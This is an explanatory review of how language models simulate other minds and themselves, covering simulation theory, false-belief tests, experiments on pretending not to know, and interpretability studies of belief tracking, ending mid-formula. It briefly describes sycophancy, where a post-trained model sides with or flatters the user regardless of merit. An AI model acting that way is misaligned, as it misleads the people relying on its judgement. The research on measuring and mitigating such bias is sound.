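# How language models simulate other minds and themselves, and how this is used to steer what they do

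## Background: simulating a mind, in people and in language models

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the first half of a letter, it writes a second half that fits. People write letters, stories and arguments from particular points of view, so a program that continues their writing well has to write from those points of view too, including those of people who know far less than the program has stored. Simulating a mind means producing what an agent would say or do, based on what that agent believes, knows and wants. The agent can be a character in a story, the user, a pupil who has not yet learned fractions, or the model itself as it would be without some piece of information.

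A hiring decision shows what that last possibility involves. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two language models short descriptions of people awaiting a decision, including an applicant for a job at a military base. The description states the applicant's race and gender, and the model must answer yes or no. In one version of the test, the researchers asked what the decision would have been "if you didn't know the gender or race of the person". The model already has both in its input, so to answer, it must work out how it would have replied to the same description without them, and give that reply.

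Nobody can check what a human recruiter would decide without knowing a candidate's race and gender, because the recruiter can't be made to forget them. With a language model, this is easy to check. The researchers delete race and gender, change the pronouns to "they", and put the question to a fresh run of the same model, called a blinded copy. In these tests, telling the models to imagine not knowing race and gender moved their answers further from the blinded copy's.

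The blinded copy is truly ignorant of the applicant's gender because that knowledge was never in its training data or its input. The model that follows the instruction only simulates ignorance, acting as if it lacked knowledge that it has. Leakage is any influence the knowledge still has on an agent who should lack it.

### How a language model produces an answer

A model's context is the text it has available when it answers: the question, any documents or developer instructions, and the conversation so far. The model uses this context to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A formula turns the logits into probabilities. The program then picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats the process.

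The formula makes a word's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. For two candidate words this gives

logit(yes) − logit(no) = ln( P(yes) / P(no) )

so the difference between two logits is the log of the odds between the two words. A difference of 0 means even odds, 1 means about 2.7 to 1 in favour of "yes", and 3 means about 20 to 1. Christian and Mazor measured decisions on this scale, which picks up changes that a bare "yes" hides. Suppose the difference is 2 when the application mentions that the applicant is a woman and 0.5 when it leaves gender out. The likelier reply is "yes" both times, but the mention of gender has multiplied the odds by about 4.5.

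The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that determine how a context becomes logits. Training sets them. In the first and largest stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the score of the word that actually came next. This is next-word prediction, and it also stores facts in the weights, because a model cannot reliably complete "The capital of France is" without having stored something about France. The weights stay fixed after training. A user can edit the context freely, but this doesn't remove what the weights hold. Deleting a line from the context is enough to hide an applicant's gender from a model, but the result of a famous election would still be stored in the weights.

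In post-training, developers then train the model further on sample conversations, human ratings and graded tasks until it reliably answers as one character, the helpful Assistant that chatbot users talk to. One apparent side effect is sycophancy, or siding with or flattering the user regardless of the merits. Christian and Mazor treat part of this, too, as a failure to set aside a fact, namely which party to a dispute is the user.

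Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which works through the problem before they give an answer. The trace becomes part of the context, so it can change the answer, but it doesn't necessarily include everything else that influenced the answer.

### Sally, Anne and the ball

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and aims to agents, including oneself, and to use them to predict behaviour. Psychologists have long tested it in children with a story about two dolls. Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. Psychologists ask the child where Sally will look for the ball when she comes back.

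Sally will look in the basket, because she did not see Anne move the ball. The story is a false-belief test, in which the right answer depends on a character's outdated belief and not on the facts. If Anne had left the ball alone, a child could have answered correctly just by saying where the ball was, without thinking about Sally. Because Anne moved it, the ball is no longer where Sally will look.

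Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first test of this type in 1983, using a puppet's chocolate instead of the ball. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), several experiments have found that four-year-olds pass and three-year-olds fail. These ages are disputed because 15-month-old infants look longer when an actor searches somewhere that does not match the actor's belief. Psychologists disagree about whether this shows that the infants understand beliefs.

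### Theory or simulation

One school, the theory-theory, holds that people work out what Sally will do by relying on mostly unconscious principles about minds. A typical principle is that if someone wants a result and believes a certain action will bring it about, they will take that action, other things being equal. Alison Gopnik and her co-authors argued that children build such principles much as scientists build a theory, by collecting evidence and revising hypotheses. Other theory-theorists think that much of the theory is innate.

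Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed the alternative, simulation theory, in separate papers in 1986, and Alvin Goldman soon became its best-known defender. On this view, a chess player can predict her opponent's move without a theory of chess players. She imagines having the opponent's position and aims, uses these pretend beliefs and wishes to decide on a move, and attributes that decision to the opponent. Her decision-making runs "off-line", meaning that she does not act on the result. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared using a theory to calculating from aerodynamics how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather, and simulation to building a model of the aeroplane and testing it. A person simulating someone else does not have to build a model because she can use her own mind as one.

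Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is really a way of using a theory. Someone who imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind has to rely on her knowledge of physics, and he saw no reason why imagining another person's beliefs should work differently. Goldman answered by distinguishing two kinds of simulation. People are nothing like bridges, so a theory has to drive their simulation of one. When the simulator and target are alike, the process itself can drive the simulation, because similar inputs go through similar machinery and produce similar outputs. The simulator then needs no beliefs about how the machinery works.

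The answer seems right, but it makes a simulation's reliability depend on how alike the two parties are. Heal herself drew a similar limit. She thought simulation suited reasoning from beliefs and wishes to a decision, but was useless for predicting what a drug will do to someone's mood, which requires knowing about the drug. A blinded copy of a language model is about as pure a case of Goldman's process-driven simulation as possible, since the machinery is identical and only the input differs. A model that merely follows an instruction to imagine not knowing something might be rerunning its own process on altered input, or it might be consulting a stored theory of how unbiased decision-makers behave, and its answer alone does not show which.

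The human evidence is divided between the two camps. The encyclopedia entry *Simulation Theory* reports that patients whose brain damage has dulled their own fear, disgust or anger are also poor at recognising that same emotion in other people's faces, although they still understand the concept. Simulation explains this well, while theory-theory has trouble with it. The endowment effect is harder for simulation to explain. People who own a coffee mug demand more money for it than they had predicted they would, and theory-theorists argue that people should not make this mistake if they predict their own behaviour by simulating it with the same mental processes that produce it. Simulationists reply that these processes work properly but receive the wrong input, because people fail to imagine already owning the mug. Most researchers now expect some mixture of the two accounts.

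In Goldman's account, a successful simulator must "quarantine" her own beliefs, keeping them out of the simulation wherever they differ from the target's. This takes effort, because it is easier to assume that the other person thinks as one does. When the quarantine fails, the simulator makes an egocentric error, attributing to the target the state she would be in herself. A child who says Sally will look in the box has made an error of this form. Simulationists take the frequency of such errors as support for their theory, but theory-theorists can explain them too, since one's own beliefs are usually a fair guide to other people's and so make a useful shortcut.

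### How well people pretend not to know

Adults make these errors as well. In hindsight bias, people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely they would have thought that outcome beforehand. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people accounts of past events, telling some of them the outcome, and asking what probabilities they would have assigned without being told. Those who knew the outcome gave it higher estimates. In later experiments, the bias persisted even when participants were instructed to overcome it.

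The curse of knowledge is the same problem applied to other people. Our own knowledge biases our judgment of what someone less informed thinks. *Children Are Cursed*, a study of three- to five-year-olds, found that the bias was stronger in the younger children and appeared only when the child knew more than the other person. This suggests the children weren't simply confused about minds, since that confusion should also cause mistakes when the child knows less.

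*The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs* (Birch and Bloom, 2007) tested adults with a more sensitive version of the Sally-Anne test. In the story, as retold in *A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty*, a girl called Vicki stores a violin in one of four boxes. People who know where the object really is usually overestimate the chance that the mistaken character will look there (Farrar and Ostojić, 2018). This bias falls short of outright failure on the test, and it does not appear in every experiment.

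These studies mostly ask people to make judgements about ignorance. Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, asked 1,001 adults to act ignorant, which is closer to what a language model has to do. 500 of them played Battleship, hunting for three ships on a grid of 25 squares, and 501 played Hangman, guessing a hidden word letter by letter. Everyone played five ordinary games and five in which the solution stayed on the screen. When the solution was shown, they had to play as though they couldn't see it, and the researchers promised a bonus for games that resembled real ones.

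The pretenders played much like people in real games. In Battleship they took 15.8 guesses on average, against 16.1 in real games. In Hangman they guessed somewhat too many wrong letters, 2.8 against 1.9, but they knew which words ought to be hard, since the typical number of misses per word in pretend games had a rank correlation of .97 with the number in real games. Their wrong guesses also made sense given what they were supposed to know.

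In the Battleship game, a player who has hit two squares in a row may have sunk a two-square boat or found part of the three-square submarine. Real players went on to check for a third square 52% of the time when the submarine had not yet been sunk, and 4% of the time once it had. Pretenders knew which ship they had hit, so the check was pointless for them, but they still made it 22% of the time in the first situation and 4% in the second. Like real players, they also slowed down after a hit and took longest over decisions of moderate uncertainty.

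Pretend games differed systematically from real ones. In Battleship, pretenders exaggerated the pauses that real players make, and their games varied too little, with fewer very lucky or very unlucky runs. In Hangman, they tended to open every game with the same letters, whatever the category of the word. Mazor and colleagues conclude that people pretend by running a simplified model of their own thinking, which keeps the salient features and loses the detail, rather than by rerunning their actual thinking with one fact missing. A rival explanation is that pretenders pushed the answer out of mind and then played normally. This would explain why they played well and why their games contained traces of the answer, but it would hardly explain why their games were more alike than real ones. Few players reported doing this (6% in Battleship, 2% in Hangman).

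The pretenders' most instructive failure came in a half-finished game where the hidden word was a six-letter fruit with A as its second, fourth and sixth letters. Of the real players, 90% guessed B or N next, evidently thinking of BANANA. Of the pretenders who had been told that the word was BANANA, 78% did the same, but only 29% of those told that it was PAPAYA chose B or N. Many of them avoided P, apparently aware that a player who didn't know the word would not think of papaya, but they failed to see that such a player would think of banana at once. The paper suggests that people can observe themselves weighing possibilities but cannot observe how those possibilities occur to them. This limit matters less in Battleship, where the rules supply the possibilities.

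Mazor and colleagues present the cartoon model as an alternative to leakage, but the fruit example looks like a case of both. Every pretender saw the same half-finished word, so if they had really not known the answer, the two groups would have made the same guesses. The gap between 78% and 29% can only come from the answer they had seen. Christian and Mazor test language models in the same way. They hold everything fixed except what the agent is supposed not to know, and check whether its behaviour changes.

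Other participants then watched replays and tried to identify the pretenders. They were right 51% of the time, no better than chance. A simple statistical classifier using three summary measures of each game reached 72% in Battleship and 60% in Hangman. Pretended ignorance can therefore fool observers and still differ measurably from real ignorance, which is a reason to distrust assessments of a simulated viewpoint based on how plausible it sounds.

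### The first accounts of language models as simulators

The idea that a language model simulates characters took shape in 2022 and 2023. Jacob Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues only that a model trained on next-word prediction can infer properties of the agent who probably wrote a text, such as beliefs and goals, and use them to predict how the text continues. Nobody has to build this ability in, because a writer's beliefs help determine the next word, so training on prediction rewards a model for inferring them.

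The same year, a pseudonymous writer, janus, published the essay *Simulators* on the forum LessWrong. Its main contribution was to distinguish the simulator, meaning the trained model, from the "simulacra" that appear in its output. The essay compared the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern everything a person does but are not a person and don't want anything. Similarly, a model can produce a liar, a saint and a talking frog in turn, and we can't tell what the model is from any one of them.

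Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds applied this idea to chatbots in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions as an illustration. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot may say it has thought of an object without having chosen one. If the user gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point in the conversation, the chatbot may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies. In their account, the model maintains a range of possible characters, which narrows with each new word.

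These arguments were about the models of their day. Andreas and janus in particular had in mind systems close to plain text predictors, which a few odd sentences could switch from one character to another. Models now get much more post-training, and the Assistant has become much more stable. According to the later persona selection model, this is because training selects and refines one of the many characters a model has learned to produce. The distinction between model and character still applies. When a model writes "Sally looks in the basket", the mistake about the ball is Sally's, not the model's. Here, "character" means any agent whose words or thoughts a model is producing or predicting, including Sally and the Assistant. Some authors say "persona".

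### What "the model itself" refers to

Once we distinguish the model from the character, the question about what "you" would have decided about the job applicant is ambiguous, because "you" could refer to three things.

When a language model simulates itself, "itself" may mean the weights. The same weights serve many conversations at once, and anyone with access to the model can run it to find out what they would produce for a given context. In self-prediction, a model states what it would do in a situation, and the statement is checked against what it does there. Such a statement is usually a claim about the weights. The claim that a blinded copy shows what the model would have decided is also about the weights.

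The question may also be addressed to the Assistant. A fair-minded professional, asked whether an applicant's gender had mattered, would say that it had not, and a model playing that professional may well give the same answer. The answer could be true of the character even if gender did affect what the model's weights computed. The Hangman players did something similar when they acted out a typical player's game, which differed slightly from the game they would have played themselves.

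"You" may also mean this one running conversation, including everything in its context so far. The conversation about the applicant includes the applicant's gender, and no later instruction removes it, so the model can only pretend not to know it there. Self-simulation means working out one's own response to a hypothetical situation by running the process that would produce it. A model can do this inside the conversation, with the unwanted fact still present, or outside it in a fresh run.

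Models can confuse their own context with that of a fresh copy of the same model. Christian and Mazor gave two models a tool for sending a prompt to such a copy, and described the copy as having no previous context. Sometimes the model correctly removed race and gender from the applicant's details but sent them without the question, as if the copy had already seen the conversation.

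## How a model keeps a character's beliefs apart from the facts

A barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without her noticing. A capable language model will answer "oat milk" if we ask what Noor believes is in the pitcher, and "almond milk" if we ask what is in it. Both answers appear in the context, so the model needs a way to pick the right one for each question. Researchers can study how it does this by recording and changing the numbers that an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, computes as it answers.

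### Reading beliefs from activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, and every layer adds something to the list. Information passes from one token to another only through components called attention heads. Each head computes a short list of numbers called a query at the current token, and another called a key at every token so far. It then gives each of those tokens a weight proportional to

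exp( q · k / √d )

where q · k is large when the query and key match well, and d is the length of the two lists. The head copies information to the current token, mostly from the tokens with the highest weights. The model computes its answer from the activations at the last token of the prompt, so anything it uses from the story has to get there.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B (a model with seven billion weights) stories like Noor's, each followed by a statement about what the pitcher contained. For every attention head, they trained one probe to detect whether the statement was true and another to detect whether the main character believed it. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. Most heads were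 no use for detecting the character's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers detected it with over 80% accuracy. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that a model that processes video also has heads that carry information about a character's belief.

A model may not use everything that a probe can find, so Zhu and colleagues also pushed the activations of the most informative heads in the direction that the probes associated with a false statement the character believes. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while random pushes had almost no effect. Its accuracy on stories where the character had seen the swap fell from 95% to 85%. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the push mostly replaced one kind of error with another. False-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of scenarios where the model answered both the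 false-belief version and the version where the character saw the swap correctly rose only from 37% to 38%.

These activations influence the answer, but a probe can't show how the model got from "Noor did not see the swap" to "oat milk".

### One story, step by step

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced the whole route using an even simpler story. Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains.

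Their main tool was activation patching. They ran the model on two versions of the story, copied activations from one run into the other at a chosen token and layer, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer changes exactly as a hypothesis predicts, the copied activations probably carry the hypothesized information.

In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the question about Bob and the bottle goes roughly like this:

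1. In layers 20–34, the activations at "Bob" carry a marker that amounts to "first character", and those at "bottle" carry one for "first object". Carla and the cup have markers for "second". Prakash and colleagues call these ordering IDs.
2. In layers 33–38, the word "beer" carries copies of Bob's and the bottle's markers alongside its own, "first drink". This binds the character, the object and its contents together.
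3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so copies of their markers also reach the last token. Attention heads match them with the copies at "beer" and bring back the marker "first drink".
4. The last token carries "first drink" until about layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, attention heads match this marker with the one at "beer" and bring back the word itself.

Steps 3 and 4 are both lookbacks. In a lookback, the model puts one copy of a marker next to some information and another where that information will be needed, and attention connects the two. This is a sensible way to read a story before knowing the question, because the model can label everything as it goes and retrieve only what the question requires.

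The best evidence for step 4 comes from an experiment that copied activations between two stories. In one story the right answer was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. In the other, the researchers reversed the order of the characters and changed the drinks, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When they copied the last token's activations from the tea story into the coffee story after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Beer was the first drink in the coffee story, so this answer would make sense if the activations represented "the first drink" at that stage.

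Now suppose the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions. He should then believe that the cup contains coffee. In layers 10–23, the model forms another marker at this new sentence for the relation between the two characters. Between layers 24 and 31, a third lookback uses the marker to bring information about Carla to the tokens of the question, so that the model treats what she did as something Bob knows. In these layers, patching only the new sentence or only the question has no effect, because the two copies of the marker no longer match, but patching both changes the answer. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the lookback retrieves Carla's ordering ID, but a story with only two characters isn't enough to settle this.

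They found the same steps in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, and preliminary evidence for them in stories like Noor's. But they patched only stories the models already got right. With three characters and three objects, the models could still handle stories in which no character could see another, but none was reliable when the story specified who could see whom.

### When belief and fact conflict

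Nobody in the restaurant has a false belief, though Bob may be ignorant about the cup. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied a case in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. They used open models of 7 and 14 billion weights from three families.

The researchers found that the model handles the colour separately from the choice between belief and reality. A small part of the activations, which they call the slot, holds the colour. They located the slot using questions about Anna's belief. When they swapped in another colour there, answers about the real cup changed 87–95% as strongly as answers about her belief. The slot therefore doesn't determine whether the model answers about Anna's belief or about the real cup.

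Whether the model answers with the fact or the character's belief depends on another small part of the activations at the end of the question, called the router. The model usually completes the neutral prompt "The cup is" with the true colour, red. Steele and colleagues took the router's activations from a prompt about someone's belief, which involved a different object and a different colour, and inserted them into the neutral prompt. The answer switched to blue, the colour the character believed the cup to be, every time, and the other prompt's colour never appeared. Removing the router for beliefs from OLMo-2-7B cut accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, because the model answered with the facts instead.

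When a model answers for Anna, the information that the cup is red is therefore still in its context and activations, but a selection step keeps it out of the answer. In the models that Steele and colleagues tested, the true colour slipped into at most 3% of answers about beliefs. But models default to the facts, so we should expect the true colour to leak into answers whenever the selection is weak. When Steele and colleagues gave a smaller model, with three billion weights, harder questions about what one person thinks another believes, it scored below chance because it tended to answer with the true colour.

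The results also show why probe results need careful interpretation. A probe on the activations at the colour words could identify with perfect accuracy whether a colour belonged to the belief or to reality, but the slot at those words that controlled the answer did not distinguish between the two.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python variables

The selection step might be specific to minds, or it might apply to anything that can be out of date. After a parked truck moves, an old photograph still shows it in its original place, just as a person who was away still believes it is there, but the photograph has no mind. In people, the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region, responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Many researchers take this as evidence that the brain has machinery dedicated to understanding minds, although some disagree.

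Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, made the comparison in a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, and added computer code, which involves neither minds nor pictures. Their matched prompts looked like this:

| | Old value is correct | New value is correct | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | A food truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane after Alice has driven away | Alice watches it move | Where would Alice go to find it? |
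| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before it moves | Someone photographs it afterwards | Where does the photograph show it? |
| Python | b = a.copy(), then a[1] changes | b = a, then a[1] changes | What is b[1]? |

In Python, b = a.copy() makes b a separate list that keeps its old contents when a changes. The line b = a only gives the same list a second name, so any change to a also appears in b. The researchers use the term "divergence" for when a belief, photograph or list no longer matches the present state of things.

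They had to separate heads that carry divergence from heads that carry the answer. Take two prompts with the same correct answer. In one, the truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue after Alice has left, so she will go to Juniper Lane. In the other, it moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane while she watches, so she will again go to Juniper Lane. The researchers copied one head's output from the first prompt into the second. A head that carries only the answer should change nothing, because the answers are identical. A head that carries divergence should make the model treat Alice's belief as outdated and shift its answer towards Elm Avenue, where the truck used to be. The mediation score measures this shift in logits:

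s = [ logit\*(c) − logit\*(t) ] − [ logit(c) − logit(t) ]

Here t is the correct answer to the prompt under test (Juniper Lane), c is the answer the hypothesis predicts after the patch (Elm Avenue), and the asterisks mark logits after the patch. If Juniper Lane's logit were 4 higher than Elm Avenue's before the patch and 1 higher after it, the head's score would be 3.

The researchers scored all 1,920 attention heads in this way. They then repeated the test with pairs where only the answer differed, and with pairs where both divergence and the answer differed. On the belief stories, the prominent divergence heads were in layers 29–35 and the heads that retrieve the answer were in layers 36–46. Only five heads belonged to both groups. When divergence and the answer changed together, each head's score was close to the sum of its two separate scores. Across all heads, this sum correlated with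 the combined scores at r = 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the divergence scores alone and 0.72 for the answer scores. This suggests two largely separate operations whose effects add up. The fit was just as good in a second model, Gemma-2-27B.

Largely the same heads tracked divergence in all three domains. Their scores on belief stories correlated at 0.87 with those on Python code and 0.76 with those on photographs. Steering gave stronger evidence. The researchers took 22 divergence heads and measured how their outputs differed between outdated and up-to-date cases in each domain. They then pushed the heads' outputs along these directions while the model answered belief questions. Directions from belief stories shifted the answer by 20.9 logits more than random pushes did, those from photographs by 23.2, and those from Python code by 15.6. The smallest of these shifts multiplies the odds by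 about six million. Applying the same directions to the wrong heads moved the answer by less than 1 logit.

Belief directions transferred less strongly to the other domains. They had 68% of the effect of photograph directions on photograph questions, and 36% of the effect of code directions on code questions.

The signal that a belief is outdated seems to lead to the word "Elm" partly by redirecting attention. On false-belief stories, the retrieval heads give more weight to the old location than to the new one. Subtracting a single "false belief" direction from the activations just before these heads reversed that preference. But the final answer rarely changed, and accuracy on false-belief stories fell only from 97% to 94%, about as far as with a random direction. Adding the direction on true-belief stories had a larger effect, cutting accuracy from 93% to 64%. The signal evidently isn't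 the only thing that determines the answer.

"Domain-general" here means that the same heads do the same job whether the prompt is about a person, a photograph or a list. Sahin and colleagues looked for machinery that the three tasks share, and they do not rule out additional machinery specific to beliefs. The stories were also regular enough that the model could be following a very abstract template. Because each prompt offered only two possible answers, it is hard to tell whether the divergence signal points to a particular stored value or just favors one of the two answers. Stories with several characters, each holding a different belief, would help settle this.

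They suggest that the divergence signal determines whether the model retrieves the old value or the new one, and that a lookback then retrieves it. The router that Steele and colleagues found has a similar role, and they report in a companion paper that the model also uses it for fictional, counterfactual and past situations. It is still unknown whether the router and the divergence heads are parts of one mechanism.

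### Does the model put itself in the character's place?

In *Testing Simulation Theory in LLMs' Theory of Mind*, Aoki and Kawahara (2025) tested whether simulation theory describes what happens inside Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They rewrote stories like Noor's from the character's point of view, changing "Noor" to "you" and beginning the answer options with "I believe". They also removed everything Noor hadn't noticed, so the rewritten story never mentioned almond milk being put in the pitcher.

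If the model simulates Noor, its activations for her story should contain the activations it would have in her place. Aoki and Kawahara fitted a linear map W that converts the activations for the original story into those for the "you" version. Next, they made a "you" version in which the barista does see the swap, and called its activations ỹ. Finally, they changed the activations x₀ for the original story to the x that minimises

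‖Wx − ỹ‖² + α‖x − x₀‖²

The first term makes the implied "you" perspective resemble that of someone who saw the swap. The second keeps the change small, and α controls how small. If the model gets Noor's belief from this implied perspective, its answer should change from oat milk to almond milk.

Some answers did flip. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with the "you" version in which the barista sees nothing, which should not change the answer, and subtracted the flips this produced. The largest net effect was 0.23 in Llama and 0.20 in Qwen. Perfect agreement with simulation theory would give 1. With about 40 test questions, 0.23 means roughly nine answers. It was also the highest result from 176 combinations of layer and α, some as low as −0.10, so chance probably contributed. Aoki and Kawahara conclude that simulation theory may partly explain how the models do it, which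 seems fair, although the evidence is weak.

This is compatible with the finding about divergence heads, because Sahin and colleagues asked whether the machinery is specific to minds, while Aoki and Kawahara asked whether a story about someone else produces activations like those for a story about "you". A simulation theorist would expect the model to reuse ordinary machinery when it reasons about Noor.

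But the activations for Noor and for "you" might be alike just because the same general machinery retrieves "oat milk" in both stories. The photographs suggest this simpler explanation, since much the same heads handle photographs and beliefs, even though nobody can take a photograph's point of view. The location of the largest effects also fits. They came at layer 75 of 80 in both models, while in the closely related Llama-3-70B the answer has already reached the last token by about layer 60. A smaller effect in Llama at layer 45 (0.18) is harder to explain this way. A useful test would be whether the activations for a photograph of the pitcher overlap with those for "you" as much as Noor's do.

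### How the ability develops

Researchers can also track how this ability develops during training, because some developers publish copies of a model saved at many points. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested such copies from two model families, Pythia and OLMo 2, in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. In one of their stories, David stores some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either in front of him or while he is out. The model then completes a sentence about where David will look.

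The models needed both enough weights and enough training text to learn the task. The Pythia models saw about 300 billion tokens and stayed at chance even with 12 billion weights. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with one billion weights, saw about 4 trillion tokens and didn't learn the task either. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights rose above chance, late in training. Steele and colleagues found that three models with 3 billion weights couldn't reliably work out a character's belief from what the character had seen, while three with 7 billion could. They warn that part of such a gap may come from how researchers ask the question. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that beliefs become easier to read from the activations in larger models and after training to follow instructions.

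A small model may well handle stated beliefs long before it can infer them, which could explain a result that seems to contradict the failure of the Pythia models. In *Mechanist* (2026), an AI system that investigates how other models work found "belief heads" in a Pythia model with one billion weights, and they developed together with the model's ability to handle beliefs. However, that study dealt with stated beliefs, whereas David's belief has to be inferred from what he saw. This difference matters, because when Steele and colleagues changed which event a character had witnessed, an inferred belief changed in about 99% of cases, while a stated belief hardly ever did.

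The larger OLMo 2 models' success depended on the wording of the prompt. When David was mistaken about where the wine was, the 13-billion-parameter model, averaged over the first and main stage of its training, was right 68% of the time if the sentence began "David thinks the wine is in the", but only 30% of the time if it began "David goes to get the wine from the". When David had watched Marta move the wine, the word "thinks" lowered accuracy from 78% to 50%. The model had partly learned to associate "thinks" with the old location, perhaps because people often write "she thinks" about someone who is wrong. Post-training improved its answers about a mistaken David when the word was absent, but "thinks" still caused errors when he was not mistaken.

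The model learned where the wine was at the beginning and end of the story before it learned what David believed, and it learned the locations better. We would expect this order if tracking beliefs builds on tracking events. But when the researchers asked where Marta thinks the wine is, the model favoured the garage, although she had moved the wine herself. It also tended to name Marta as the person who first put the wine there. A reader who understood why David is mistaken would not make these errors. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have a collection of overlapping sensitivities instead of one coherent ability.

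Nearly all of this evidence comes from mid-sized open models and stories of a few sentences, usually with two characters and one change. Patching requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on the strongest commercial systems. The models also had to answer immediately, usually with a single word. None of these experiments tested models that first write a reasoning trace, which could include the fact that Noor didn't see the swap.

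## Acting on what others know and on what one does not know oneself

The experiments on activations mostly used stories that the models already got right. Researchers have argued since 2023 about how often models get such stories right. They first disagreed over scores on false-belief tests, and then over whether a model that can state a character's belief also uses it.

### The dispute over test scores

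The psychologist Michal Kosinski started the argument early in 2023 with a story about a bag that is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, but she reads the label. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". Kosinski concluded from results like this that the model performed about as well as a nine-year-old child. In the version of his paper published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks.

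*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed small details of the same stories. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a good average score. If a machine answers 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised some answers rather than learned to multiply.

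It is less clear that these are failures to understand beliefs. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) found that models often fail the transparent-bag story because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) found GPT-4 almost perfect on ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones, and confirmed that GPT models do badly on altered ones. But when 757 people were given the altered stories, they failed half of the alterations too. So a failure on one of these stories is weak evidence that a model has no theory of mind.

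Strachan and colleagues also showed that GPT-4's answers can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. When the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that the story didn't give enough information, which counted as an error. When they asked whether she more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time.

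*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a program that records what each character has seen and searches for stories that a particular model gets wrong. On the hardest kinds of story, accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. The program picked each story because it was hard for the model under test, so these figures don't show how common such failures are. The models also had trouble keeping track of where objects were, which they must do to work out who has a false belief about an object's location.

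### Stating a belief and using it

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) asks three questions about each of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary is aware of the mould (awareness), whether she will pay or report it (behaviour), and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable (judgement). Each question has two answers, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-5 scored 98.5% on awareness, 64.4% on behaviour and 40.0% on judgement.

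A score below 50% means that the model is not just guessing. It tends to judge Mary's purchase unreasonable because of the mould, although it has just said that she doesn't know about it, which is leakage. Some of the judgement errors may come from the wording of the question, since one can read "reasonable" as asking whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea. The behaviour question doesn't have this ambiguity, and models still did much worse on it than on the awareness question.

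Some models did much better when reminded of their own answer about awareness. With that answer in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgement, while GPT-4o's judgement score rose only from 15% to 42%. Asking Claude to reason step by step helped it less. In a story where Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that her neighbour would keep away and alert animal control. Its reasoning left out the fact that the neighbour doesn't know about the snake.

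Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most benchmarks measure the wrong thing. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to it. They measure the second by regret, the gap between the reward the best response would have earned and the reward the model received:

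regret = Σₜ ( r\*ₜ − rₜ )

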